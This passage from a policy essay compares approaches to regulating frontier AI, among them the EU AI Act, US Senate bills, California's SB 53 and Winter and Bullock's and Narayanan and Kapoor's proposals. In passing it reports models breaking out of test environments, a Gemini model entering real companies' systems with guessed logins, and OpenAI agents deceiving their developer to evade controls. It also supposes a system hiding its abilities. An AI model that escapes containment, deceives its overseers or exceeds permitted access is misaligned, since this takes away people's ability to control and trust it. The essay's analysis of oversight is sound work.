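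A Code of Practice drafted by independent experts turns the duties into procedures. A company that signs the code's safety chapter writes down in advance how much risk it will accept, then gives the Commission's AI Office a report on each new model explaining why the risk is acceptable. The report is close to a safety case, except that the company largely sets its own limit. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused. A company that does not sign must show in some other way that it meets the duties.

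The Commission could not enforce these rules for the first year. On August 2, 2026, it gained the power to evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market and fine a provider up to 3% of global turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with a turnover of 20 billion euros could face a fine of 600 million.

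The AI Act does not require a license. A developer may release a model unless officials find a problem and step in, whereas licensing would keep the model off the market until officials approved it. If officials were slow, licensing would delay the company's release, while the AI Act would leave the public exposed. The evaluation unit had 36 staff as enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

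### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The summer's break-ins were the Commission's first test. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on Euronews reporting. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, did not name the companies, but said the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. She said the requests covered, among other things, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

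By December 6 the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a Bloomberg report summarized in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The investigations could open in December or slip to January. The Commission had also asked whether the breaches affected any organizations in the EU. Publicly, its spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

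The Commission may not have the authority to penalize either company. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model reaches the market, and both companies' models broke out during tests. Legal experts therefore doubt that the rules cover these cases. Bloomberg's sources say the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

Both sides can find support in the text. The exemption is plainly worded, but it does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and according to the Act's preamble, developers are expected to manage systemic risk over a model's entire life. A test that was supposed to stay in a closed environment but reached someone else's servers does not fit neatly into either exempt testing or real-world testing. A company's claim to the exemption would probably be weaker if the model was already on sale at the time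 of the test.

If the skeptical lawyers are right, the strictest AI law in Europe does not cover the stage at which the models caused the damage. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, the journalist Joana Soares (2026) adds a third company to the list. Google said in September that a Gemini model had entered three real companies' systems during a cybersecurity test, after guessing login details that it believed the test allowed it to use. Development licenses like those Anderljung and colleagues described in 2023 would cover such tests. The EU could also narrow its exemption.

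South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, is less strict. Developers that use at least 10^26 operations to train a model must identify, assess and reduce its risks throughout its life and report the results to the science ministry. They do not need approval to release the model. The ministry can order corrections, but the maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least a year.

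### The bill that the Senate blocked

On September 29, 2026, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, sought unanimous consent for the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. That procedure fails if a single senator objects (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected, so senators never voted on the bill itself.

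According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), the proposal would have had an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Frontier developers would have had to adopt safety plans and give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release. They would have had 30 days to report a safety or security incident, or 72 hours if it posed an imminent threat to national security. Warner's earlier Secure AI Development Act also called for tests before release but kept incident reporting voluntary, according to IAPP's *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails*.

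The board could have used its 45 days of access to test a model, but that access would not have given it a veto. Its power over a developer would have come from its standards. Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, wanted those standards to be mandatory because he doubted that companies heading for the largest stock-market listings in history would put safety ahead of their share price.

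Cruz replied that the bill gave the board and the department too much authority, and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges". Judges would be harder for a president to pressure than a Commerce Department board, but they would also be slower, which matters if a model is about to go on sale. Cruz also wanted any federal standard to deal with the "patchwork" of state AI laws, and he was working on his own catastrophic-risk bill with the Republican leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar.

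A draft from Senate negotiators came closer to licensing than Warner's bill did. It would have placed a legal duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Two days after that report, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published a coalition letter (ARI, 2026) that asked senators for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits, but insisted that states stay free to go further. That last condition would be hard to reconcile with what Cruz wanted. The bipartisan talks had stalled by the morning of Warner's attempt, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

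Some Republicans support compulsory testing. Josh Hawley of Missouri called for it in a newspaper article on the day Cruz objected. He and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal had spent part of September pressing for a vote on their own AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). The evaluation bill they introduced in 2025 would set up a testing program in the Department of Energy and forbid developers to release an advanced system without taking part, with fines of at least $1 million a day. Developers would not necessarily have to pass the tests.

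### Whether licensing protects incumbents

Critics argue that licensing would protect the companies that already lead. A safety case costs about as much for a small company as for a large one, and a new company can run out of money while it waits for a decision. Employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft contributed to the 2023 paper, which reinforces this criticism. Anderljung and colleagues recognized the problem and suggested that governments subsidize smaller organizations' compliance costs.

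The usual reply is that very few developers would need a license. Bengio and colleagues would apply the closest scrutiny to the few most powerful systems, trained on billion-dollar supercomputers, and would spare small, predictable models and low-risk academic research undue bureaucracy. If a safety case cost $20 million, it would add 2% to the cost of a billion-dollar project, and a developer that had raised the billion could probably raise the extra money. Most startups build on other companies' models and would never need to apply. The reply is weaker for a company trying to become the next frontier developer, which would face the full burden before it had much revenue.

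The case for licensing gets weaker as training gets cheaper. Bengio and colleagues estimated in 2024 that chips were becoming 1.4 times more cost-effective each year and training methods 2.5 times more efficient, for a combined gain of 3.5 times. At that pace, a model that costs a billion dollars to train today would cost about $23 million in three years, and the same safety case would nearly double the price. The authority could keep licensing models of that ability, which would cover more and smaller firms every year, or it could raise the threshold and let anyone build what it had recently thought too dangerous to release without a license.

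## The case for building regulatory capacity first

An authority that licensed AI models would need staff who could find the flaws in a safety case, and governments employ few such people. Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI argue in *Radical Optionality* (2026) that governments should hire them, and start collecting information about frontier models, before deciding whether heavy rules are necessary. They use "optionality" to mean having good choices left when a decision can no longer wait. They call their approach "radical" because it asks governments to spend almost unlimited money, energy and political capital on preparing, while avoiding overregulation for now.

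### Four assumptions

Winter and Bullock rest their argument on four assumptions:

- There is a real possibility that developers will build transformative AI within ten years, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
- Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what benefits and risks they will bring, or how society can best manage them.
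- A technology that powerful, with military as well as civilian uses, will inevitably need some government oversight.
- Building the institutions for that oversight takes years, so governments cannot wait until the technology exists.

The argument depends most on the fourth assumption. If a government could recruit experts and write rules in a few months, it could accept the other three assumptions and still sensibly wait until the danger was plain. The European experience suggests that governments cannot move that quickly, since the Commission's evaluation unit still had only 36 staff two years after the AI Act became law.

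The first assumption is more modest than it seems. Restating the case in July, Bullock (2026) wrote that anyone who sees even a small chance of such systems should find the argument overwhelmingly strong. The second assumption separates Winter and Bullock from supporters of bans and licensing. If officials cannot tell which danger they face, a detailed rule written today may well address the wrong one.

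The argument also depends on an unlisted assumption that governments will see the danger clearly and early enough to use the capacity they have built. Winter and Bullock expect strict rules to become necessary if dire risks to public safety are "manifesting". An AI system that hid its abilities until nobody could stop it would give a well-staffed agency little more warning than anyone else. Better testing improves the odds of catching such a system, but we don't know by how much.

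### Between precaution and the market

The precautionary principle holds that lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay action against serious or irreversible harm. Its strictest form forbids anything that might endanger the public until someone proves it safe. Winter and Bullock call this bad policy, because a rule can do more harm than the risk it addresses. They object less to the European Union's version, which weighs the costs of regulating against the costs of not regulating.

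They also answer the argument that extinction would be an infinite loss, so that even a tiny chance of it outweighs any finite benefit. They reply that restricting research in democracies might not make extinction less likely, because research would continue in authoritarian states. They add that powerful AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, so developing it could also bring a possibly infinite gain. This second reply works against someone who relies on infinity alone, but it does not persuade someone who thinks AI is much more likely to cause a final catastrophe than to prevent one.

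Winter and Bullock have no way to calculate the answer, so they rely on a rule of thumb that new technologies have usually benefited society in the long run. The historical record is a poor guide to extinction, however, because nobody would survive to record a technology that caused it. They have stronger evidence that legislatures struggle to foresee technological change. Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act in 1992 to deal with home taping, and the personal computer made most of the Act obsolete almost at once. Legislatures also find it hard to undo a regulatory system once they have set it up.

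On the other side, libertarians such as Adam Thierer favor "permissionless innovation", with government limited to enforcing existing laws and encouraging voluntary standards. Winter and Bullock share much of his suspicion of regulators. They think excessive regulation of nuclear power has probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths from air pollution that cheap nuclear energy would have prevented. But hardly anyone wants a free market in nuclear weapons. If AI becomes as important to armies as those weapons are, governments will step in, and an unprepared government is likely to regulate harshly and clumsily. On this view, even a company that dislikes regulation should want competent regulators. Someone who expects AI to remain ordinary software can reject this argument without contradiction, and Winter and Bullock suspect that many who favor leaving AI to the market tacitly expect that.

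### What governments would acquire

Winter and Bullock begin with duties to disclose information. A transparency duty makes a company publish material such as its safety plan, so that academics and rival engineers can examine it. A reporting duty makes the company give information to an agency in confidence, which allows for more detail without giving away trade secrets. Winter and Bullock want both, with the confidential reports going to the federal government because most states cannot store them securely or make much use of them. President Biden's order on reporting led to a proposed rule of this kind, which officials abandoned after President Trump revoked the order. The next step would be to have auditors check whether a company's safety plan is adequate and whether the company follows it.

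Companies may leave out of their reports things that their employees know. Most whistleblower laws protect workers who report a violation, but a model can be dangerous without breaking any law. Winter and Bullock give the example of Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. Releasing a model like that without warning would probably have been legal. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill by the Republican senator Chuck Grassley, would protect employees who tell a government agency about a "substantial and specific" danger even if no law has been broken. Railroad workers already have similar protection. Since August 2026, the European Union has protected people who report violations of the AI Act, but generally not those who report dangers that break no EU law.

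Governments would also share what they learn among their own agencies and with close allies. The American and British testing institutes already exchange results and have jointly tested AI models before release. Governments could also issue antitrust guidance assuring competing AI companies that they may warn one another about safety problems.

Winter and Bullock would let an agency, rather than the legislature, define which models the rules cover. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model built on a base model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. That figure excludes earlier experiments, but the bill's cutoff would still have become outdated. Changing it would have required a new bill, whereas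 an agency could have changed it far sooner. The drawback is that unelected officials would decide who must follow the rules. Winter and Bullock would limit that power by narrowing the agency's discretion and keeping it under elected oversight.

For testing, they want Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that evaluates models, a statutory basis, more money and a broader mandate. They would also subsidize independent testers such as METR. Part of the benefit is practice, since people who have tested many harmless models will be better at testing a dangerous one.

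Model weights, the trained numbers that make up a model, also need to be secure. A government that persuades a company to hold back a dangerous model gains little if a foreign intelligence service has already stolen a copy. Winter and Bullock propose detailed voluntary security standards, which the US government could make a condition of federal grants and contracts. Better hiring would support all the other measures, and they suggest higher pay, faster recruitment and a reserve corps of private experts whom the government could call on in an emergency.

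The plan leaves out broader emergency powers because a government could use those powers against companies it dislikes. It would therefore make governments much better informed without making it much easier for them to stop a model.

### State laws in California and New York

California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, is the main American example of this approach. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks. According to the law firm O'Melveny, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services recurring assessments of the catastrophic risk from their internal use of their models, and they face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or to law enforcement within 24 hours if the threat is imminent, according to an official analysis for the California Assembly. The California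 Legislature exempted these reports from public-records requests. The office sends its own reports to the governor and the Legislature. SB 53 does not let the office order a developer to change or withdraw a model, and the agency that reviews the law's definitions can only recommend changes to the Legislature.

Such a law might be expected to cover events like the Hugging Face break-in. But at a hearing on August 10, 2026, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

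*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why. California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically, with four categories. Three require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if it does so outside a test designed to elicit that behavior and the episode shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents arguably did deceive their developer in this way outside such a test, but the greater risk is harder to show because the break-in injured nobody and did limited financial damage. Arnold and Llerena object that a company often cannot know whether an incident points to a greater risk until someone investigates it, and a report is supposed to prompt that investigation.

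California learned about the summer's most important incident when OpenAI told the public. Outside investigators saw only what OpenAI showed them, and they agreed not to examine how well the company had responded. The state's attorney general has since opened an investigation. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at a hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

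Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments also narrowed the law's whistleblower protection. It covers employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" catastrophic risk, so an engineer who came across the agents' message board while doing other work might have to rely on California's general law, which protects reports of legal violations.

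New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties to publish safety plans and report incidents. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, but it does not take effect until January 1, 2027, so it has not yet given the state any information. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Because New York uses California's definition of an incident, the shorter deadline would not have helped with the Hugging Face break-in.

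### Early access for the federal government

President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets up a voluntary arrangement for testing models before release. Officials maintain a classified set of tests for hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government up to 30 days of access before they release such a model to other trusted partners. A May draft would have allowed 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

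The government therefore learns how good a model is at breaking into computers before most customers can use it. The government can use that time to repair its own systems and, together with the developer, choose hospitals, banks or utilities to get the model early so they can find their own weak points. The order's tests do not cover biological weapons or a model's tendency to act against its developer's wishes, but CAISI's separate voluntary agreements with major developers cover biological and chemical risks, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

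The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes compulsory licensing or approval before release. Officials who found a dangerous model would have to persuade the developer to wait or use another legal power, as the Commerce Department did that same month in its order against Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. A developer that remembers the Commerce order may find it hard to refuse a request for early access. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. A commentary in War on the Rocks argues instead that the Anthropic case shows the voluntary approach is failing and that the country needs the kind of standing body the order was written to avoid.

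*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that officials finished the detailed framework in August but had not published it by mid-October. According to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026), an NSA official who said in August that the agency wanted access to "all" models would not name the companies taking part. Some secrecy is reasonable, since publishing a hacking test would help companies train for it. But Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) points out that secrecy also leaves allies and outside researchers guessing. Conner asks whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with other governments, a practice Winter and Bullock wanted to expand. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* proposes that Congress assign each agency's role by statute and have CAISI,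 rather than the intelligence agencies, lead evaluation.

### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain set up its institute in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025. It is part of the government's science and technology department and tests leading models, often before release, by agreement with their developers. Its researchers examine how much a model could help someone with hacking or with biological or chemical weapons, whether its safeguards withstand determined attackers, and whether it might escape human control. By the end of 2025 they had found a way past the safeguards of every system they had tested.

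The institute can tell the developer what it found, advise ministers, share its results with other governments and publish them, but it cannot demand access to a model or stop a release. A developer that disliked its conclusions could stop cooperating, which gives the institute a reason to be tactful.

Winter and Bullock consider it the best body of its kind. Bullock writes that it has ten times the funding of its American counterpart, and successive British governments have made hiring researchers from the leading laboratories one of its performance targets. Even so, he and Winter think Britain spends far less than a rational government would if it took transformative AI seriously.

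### Whether prepared governments would act

A government can keep preparing indefinitely, because every test leaves some uncertainty, which is a reason to run another. Companies that accept mild duties can also cite them as grounds for rejecting stricter ones. California's history gives these worries some support. SB 1047 would have required annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down, but it was vetoed, and the compromise that followed, SB 53, required neither. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face incident. He is not neutral, but an audit requirement would have given California a source of information that did not depend on OpenAI's goodwill.

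Winter and Bullock do not answer this objection directly. Their closest argument is that an international ban or a halt to data centers has no chance of passing soon, so people who want stricter rules should support capacity-building in the meantime. This is persuasive if the alternative is nothing, but less so if a mild law takes the place of a stricter one that could have passed. SB 1047, a stricter bill, had already passed both houses of the California legislature.

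California's actions since the break-in are a better reply. On September 18, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). Two months later, the state published its recommendations, which include state safety standards, independent testing throughout training and use, wider incident reporting, and powers to order an emergency shutdown and to cap recursive self-improvement (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). OpenAI, whose leaders opposed SB 1047, has asked California to toughen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

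*Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes SB 53 as a first step, meant to produce evidence for later policy. So far this has happened only partly. California's recommendations are not law, and the evidence that prompted them came mostly from what companies chose to disclose. SB 53's incident reports contributed little or nothing. The law may still have helped by giving legislators a responsible office to question.

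The worry is harder to dismiss in the United States. Winter and Bullock argue against overriding state AI laws before a federal replacement exists, noting that Congress enacted only 27 bills in 2023. That low output also suggests that Congress would not pass a strict AI law within weeks of an alarming test result. An agency would have to act under its existing powers, and Winter and Bullock do not want to expand emergency powers. They do mention rules that a legislature passes in advance and that take effect only if a specified event occurs. Such rules would largely answer the objection, but Winter and Bullock present them only as one option for making rules flexible. Without them, a well-informed agency could have to wait for Congress to act.

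Winter and Bullock spend more time on the opposite fear, that officials given new powers will use them where they aren't needed. They reply that duties to report, test and protect whistleblowers are hard to abuse, and that elected politicians can supervise the agencies. The reply is fair, but these measures give officials little power to act, which reassures companies and troubles people who expect a crisis.

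### What the measures would cost

Winter and Bullock say their measures would place only negligible burdens on AI companies, and that the real cost would fall on taxpayers. LawAI's *Radical Optionality* (2026), which announces the essay, concedes that some safety measures slow innovation but holds that the proposed ones do not. This is convincing for the simplest reporting duties. The abandoned Biden rule would have required about five companies to send one email every few months, and they did not object to the basic idea during the public consultation.

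The duties that would have caught the Hugging Face incident are heavier. Arnold and Llerena want companies to report failures before they cause harm, disclose more about unreleased models, and answer to agencies with investigative powers. They suggest limiting the cost through measures such as periodic reports for less urgent matters, brief emergency notices with details later, and permission to combine and anonymize reports. These would help, though companies would still need staff and records to supply the details. Winter and Bullock acknowledge that audits cost even more.

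Early access for government testing can delay a model's release. If the testing runs alongside the company's own final checks, a 30-day review might add no delay, but if it starts after them, customers wait an extra month. Fortune (2026) reports that smaller laboratories outside the White House talks are unhappy about not knowing which models the framework covers or who gets early access to the best ones. This secrecy comes from how the administration designed its program, and publishing the non-sensitive parts would mostly solve the problem.

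Winter and Bullock argue that even a 95% chance of wasting public money would be acceptable, because a 5% chance of improving the outcome would repay the cost a thousand times over. That depends on the size of the improvement. A $10 billion program with a 5% chance of success is worth its cost if success is worth more than $200 billion. Preventing a catastrophe is easily worth that much, but a slightly better reporting form may not be, so governments would still have to choose among measures. More funding also can't immediately increase the number of qualified researchers, and those who join a government testing team may be leaving a company's safety team.

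People who think the danger is close would worry more about the risk society runs while governments prepare and developers carry on. Winter and Bullock answer that nobody has shown that restricting AI in democracies would reduce that risk. If they are wrong, a few years of preparation could be the most harmful part of the plan.

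## The case for strengthening society instead of controlling AI development

Winter and Bullock want governments to prepare now so that they can restrict AI models later if they must. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor support much of the same preparation, but they think restricting models is mostly the wrong goal. They want regulators to concentrate on how people use AI, and governments to protect whatever a misused or faulty system could damage, such as hospital networks and power grids. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the term does not imply that AI's effects will be minor.

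### Why they expect AI's effects to be slow

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between invention, innovation and adoption. Researchers invent methods, such as large language models. Companies innovate by turning these methods into products, and people and organizations adopt the products by changing how they work. Invention can be very fast, but the effects on society come mostly from adoption, which in their view takes decades.

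Their main example is electricity, which did little for measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station. The gains came once factory owners had rearranged their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Testing can be slow too. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to improve through practice and correction because mistakes on real roads can kill people. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, used a similar loop to learn superhuman chess in hours by playing against itself.

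The figures on AI adoption are disputed. About 40% of American adults were using generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, while personal computers took three years to reach 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor object that computers cost far more and that the comparison leaves out how many hours people use the product.

Slow adoption would give regulators time to respond, but only to harms that result from adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a May 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for any organization to change its habits. For misuse, they therefore argue instead that defenders can use AI at least as well as attackers can.

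### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor are concerned with power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. Modern people have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but can alter the climate because they have better tools and knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another such tool, so they think an AI system should be compared with people who also have AI. People who fear superintelligence usually compare a very clever machine with an unaided human instead. Narayanan and Kapoor expect few real-world tasks to be like chess, where a human partner adds almost nothing to the machine.

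"AI as Normal Technology" accepts that AI's capabilities may increase indefinitely. It proposes stopping those capabilities from becoming power through ordinary engineering controls: giving a system access only to what its task requires, monitoring what it does, and making its actions reversible. It also predicts that the market will help, because a poorly controlled system would make too many mistakes to be worth buying.

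But buyers can punish only the mistakes they notice. If a company's staff approve an AI system's decisions because they can no longer check them, the system has most of the power even though the staff are formally in charge. Narayanan and Kapoor recognize that companies will be tempted to let AI complete larger tasks without supervision, but think the added risk will restrain them. This is plausible for a bank but less so for a laboratory racing its rivals.

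### Why limiting access could make society more fragile

Narayanan and Kapoor use "nonproliferation" for policies that limit who can build or obtain powerful AI, including licensing, export controls and bans on open-weight models. They doubt these limits would last, because the necessary knowledge is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper. Nuclear nonproliferation was at least somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium. Narayanan and Kapoor see no equivalent for AI. Advanced chips come closest, but controlling chips does not stop people from downloading models that others have trained, and they say publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best.

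They also think the limits would cause harm while they were in force. If thousands of products relied on the same few models, one flaw could expose them all, as flaws in Microsoft Windows let computer worms spread in the 2000s. Fewer researchers outside the leading companies could study the models closely. And a government that relied on keeping dangerous models scarce might neglect its other defenses, so a single theft or a cheaper training method would leave the public unprotected.

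This is a strong argument against relying on restrictions alone, but a weaker one against using them to gain time, since a few months may be enough to repair a lot of software. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that evaluation before release, done well, could give defenders that time.

They also object to restrictions on grounds of liberty. They call an intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it acts on anticipated harm, burdens people not directly responsible for that harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption later made online banking possible. The episode shows the harm an overreaction can do, but nobody had feared that encryption would end human control.

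### How the position had moved by November 2026

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a new research nonprofit, STABL, and restated the position. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of its effects will depend on how fast people and organizations change. They criticize many AI executives for ignoring such bottlenecks, and say that some of the industry's strongest critics make the same mistake by concentrating on slowing capabilities. They are almost as critical of people who defend existing institutions against any change. For example, if clinical trials slow down new medicines, they ask whether trials could be faster.

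Much of this is a change of emphasis, since the 2025 essay already allowed for transformative technologies. The change on recursive self-improvement is more substantial. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the speed of progress in AI methods was "not directly relevant" to its impacts. Kapoor and colleagues now plan to test regularly whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research, to get early warning. In the first round, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers the agents produced.

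They also want resilience to become central to managing AI risk, and call it the most neglected part today. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* similarly contrasts the detailed plans for building and aligning AI with how little anyone says about preparing society for it. Jackson (2026), of the research organization RAND, argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that resilience belongs at the core of a competitive national AI strategy.

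### What a resilience policy contains

Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience policies into four kinds, and they expect the first three to be useful whatever AI turns out to be. The first protects institutions that AI may weaken, such as a free press. The second builds capacity through research funding, transparency rules and technical expertise in government. The third consists of specific defenses, such as early warning systems, incident reports and help for defenders who adopt AI. Most policies of the second and third kinds would fit easily into Winter and Bullock's plan.

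The fourth kind of measure is a gamble. Examples include encouraging competition through open-weight releases and spreading authority among several regulators. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that such measures would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend pursuing them cautiously and being ready to change course.

### A cyberattack with a public tool

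Suppose a criminal gang downloads an open-weight model that is good at finding software flaws. The gang wants to use it to break into a hospital and lock its records for ransom. Nobody can recall the model, so the defense has to work without controlling it.

The company that makes the hospital's software can run a similar model on its own code before the gang does, with the advantage of knowing how the code is supposed to work. It can also pay outside researchers who report flaws. Once the company issues a repair, the hospital has to install it. The hospital should also divide its network so that a break-in at the billing office does not reach the wards. If the gang gets in anyway, offline backups let the hospital restore its records without paying.

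The WannaCry attack of 2017 used a hacking tool stolen from the US National Security Agency and published online. Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier that protected computers against the tool. Many computers in England's National Health Service did not have the patch, and the attack disrupted at least 80 of the service's 236 trusts. Anyone could get the tool, but it did its damage where people had not installed the patch. A capable AI model would make defense harder by finding flaws that nobody has patched yet, which is why dividing networks and keeping backups matter.

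The software company would pay to find and repair flaws, and would pass the cost on to its customers. The hospital would pay for backups and staff, which a poor hospital may not be able to afford. Narayanan and Kapoor want AI-assisted security testing extended to schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses. They call existing company programs, such as Project Glasswing and OpenAI's cybersecurity grants, insufficient, but give much less detail about who should fund the rest. Taxpayers have a good reason to contribute, because patients and neighboring hospitals suffer when one hospital shuts down.

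### A virus built from mail-order DNA

Someone who uses a public model to plan the construction of a dangerous virus still needs genetic material, equipment and practical skill to build it. Narayanan and Kapoor would put the defenses at the steps after planning.

Laboratories routinely order DNA from commercial suppliers. A Canadian team rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from mail-order DNA for about $100,000. Suppliers can check each order against a list of dangerous sequences, verify the customer's identity, and refuse suspicious orders. Refusing the order stops the attack even if an AI model gave the attacker perfect advice. Screening would not stop a government laboratory that makes its own DNA or someone who steals a virus from a freezer.

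Attackers can also use AI to disguise an order. In 2025, Microsoft researchers reported that AI-redesigned versions of toxic proteins could get past commercial screening software. They and the software's makers then produced an update that caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. The update still missed about 3%, which illustrates why Narayanan and Kapoor want several further defenses, including controls on dangerous materials and trusted experts who try to beat the system.

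Suppliers currently pay much of the cost of screening. A supplier that skips it can charge less and attract the customers others turn away, so voluntary screening leaves a gap that a law covering every supplier would narrow. If an attacker still released a virus, monitoring and vaccines could limit the epidemic, mostly at public expense.

Governments have long spent too little on resilience. Narayanan and Kapoor partly blame the way American government works. Resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, while the president alone can issue an order against an AI company, which puts the burden on the firms that created the risk. This explanation weakens their case, because if Congress can't fund hospital security or require DNA screening, the practical alternative to controlling AI may be doing very little.

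### The harms AI already causes

Other critics object to focusing on extinction at all, because they think it draws effort away from present harms such as discrimination by automated systems, fraud with cloned voices and the power of a few large companies. The linguist Emily Bender, one of the best known of these critics, argues in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that "artificial intelligence" does not refer to any coherent set of technologies, although people use the term to decide where resources go. On that view, a law against dangerous "AI" would be based on an incoherent category.

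Richard Seymour argues in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that executives who say their product could kill everyone are also telling investors how important it is. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Philip Ball calls extinction a story imposed by the industry itself, and Truthdig's *Discipline and Punish* (2026) says the threat misdirects both opposition and regulation. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026) suggests this could do direct harm, because exaggerating what AI can do has encouraged its use in war and health care before it was ready.

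A motive to exaggerate is a good reason to check a claim, but it does not make the claim false. Hinton and Bengio, who do not sell chatbots, give similar warnings. In three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested whether such warnings displace other concerns. They showed people headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. Headlines about catastrophic risks made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern.

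That is fairly good evidence against displacement in public opinion, but weak evidence against it among legislators, who have limited time, or foundations, which divide a fixed budget. Congress passes few laws, so it could easily use its one chance at an AI bill to address the wrong danger.

But many measures would serve both purposes. Whistleblower protection can cover an engineer who discovers discrimination as well as one who discovers a dangerous model. Incident reporting can also cover both problems if legislators define an incident broadly, which California did not. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* treats extinction and corporate power as parts of one complaint, that private companies have too much say over the human future. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* argues that the left has largely refused to engage seriously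 with AI and has ceded the debate to the right.

The two concerns do conflict over measures that would leave fewer companies in the market. Narayanan and Kapoor side with the critics on such measures, because they think inequality, surveillance and concentrated power matter far more than extinction if AI is a normal technology. A review in the legal journal Jotwell notes that their case against drastic intervention does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes.

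### Lind's comparison with Covid

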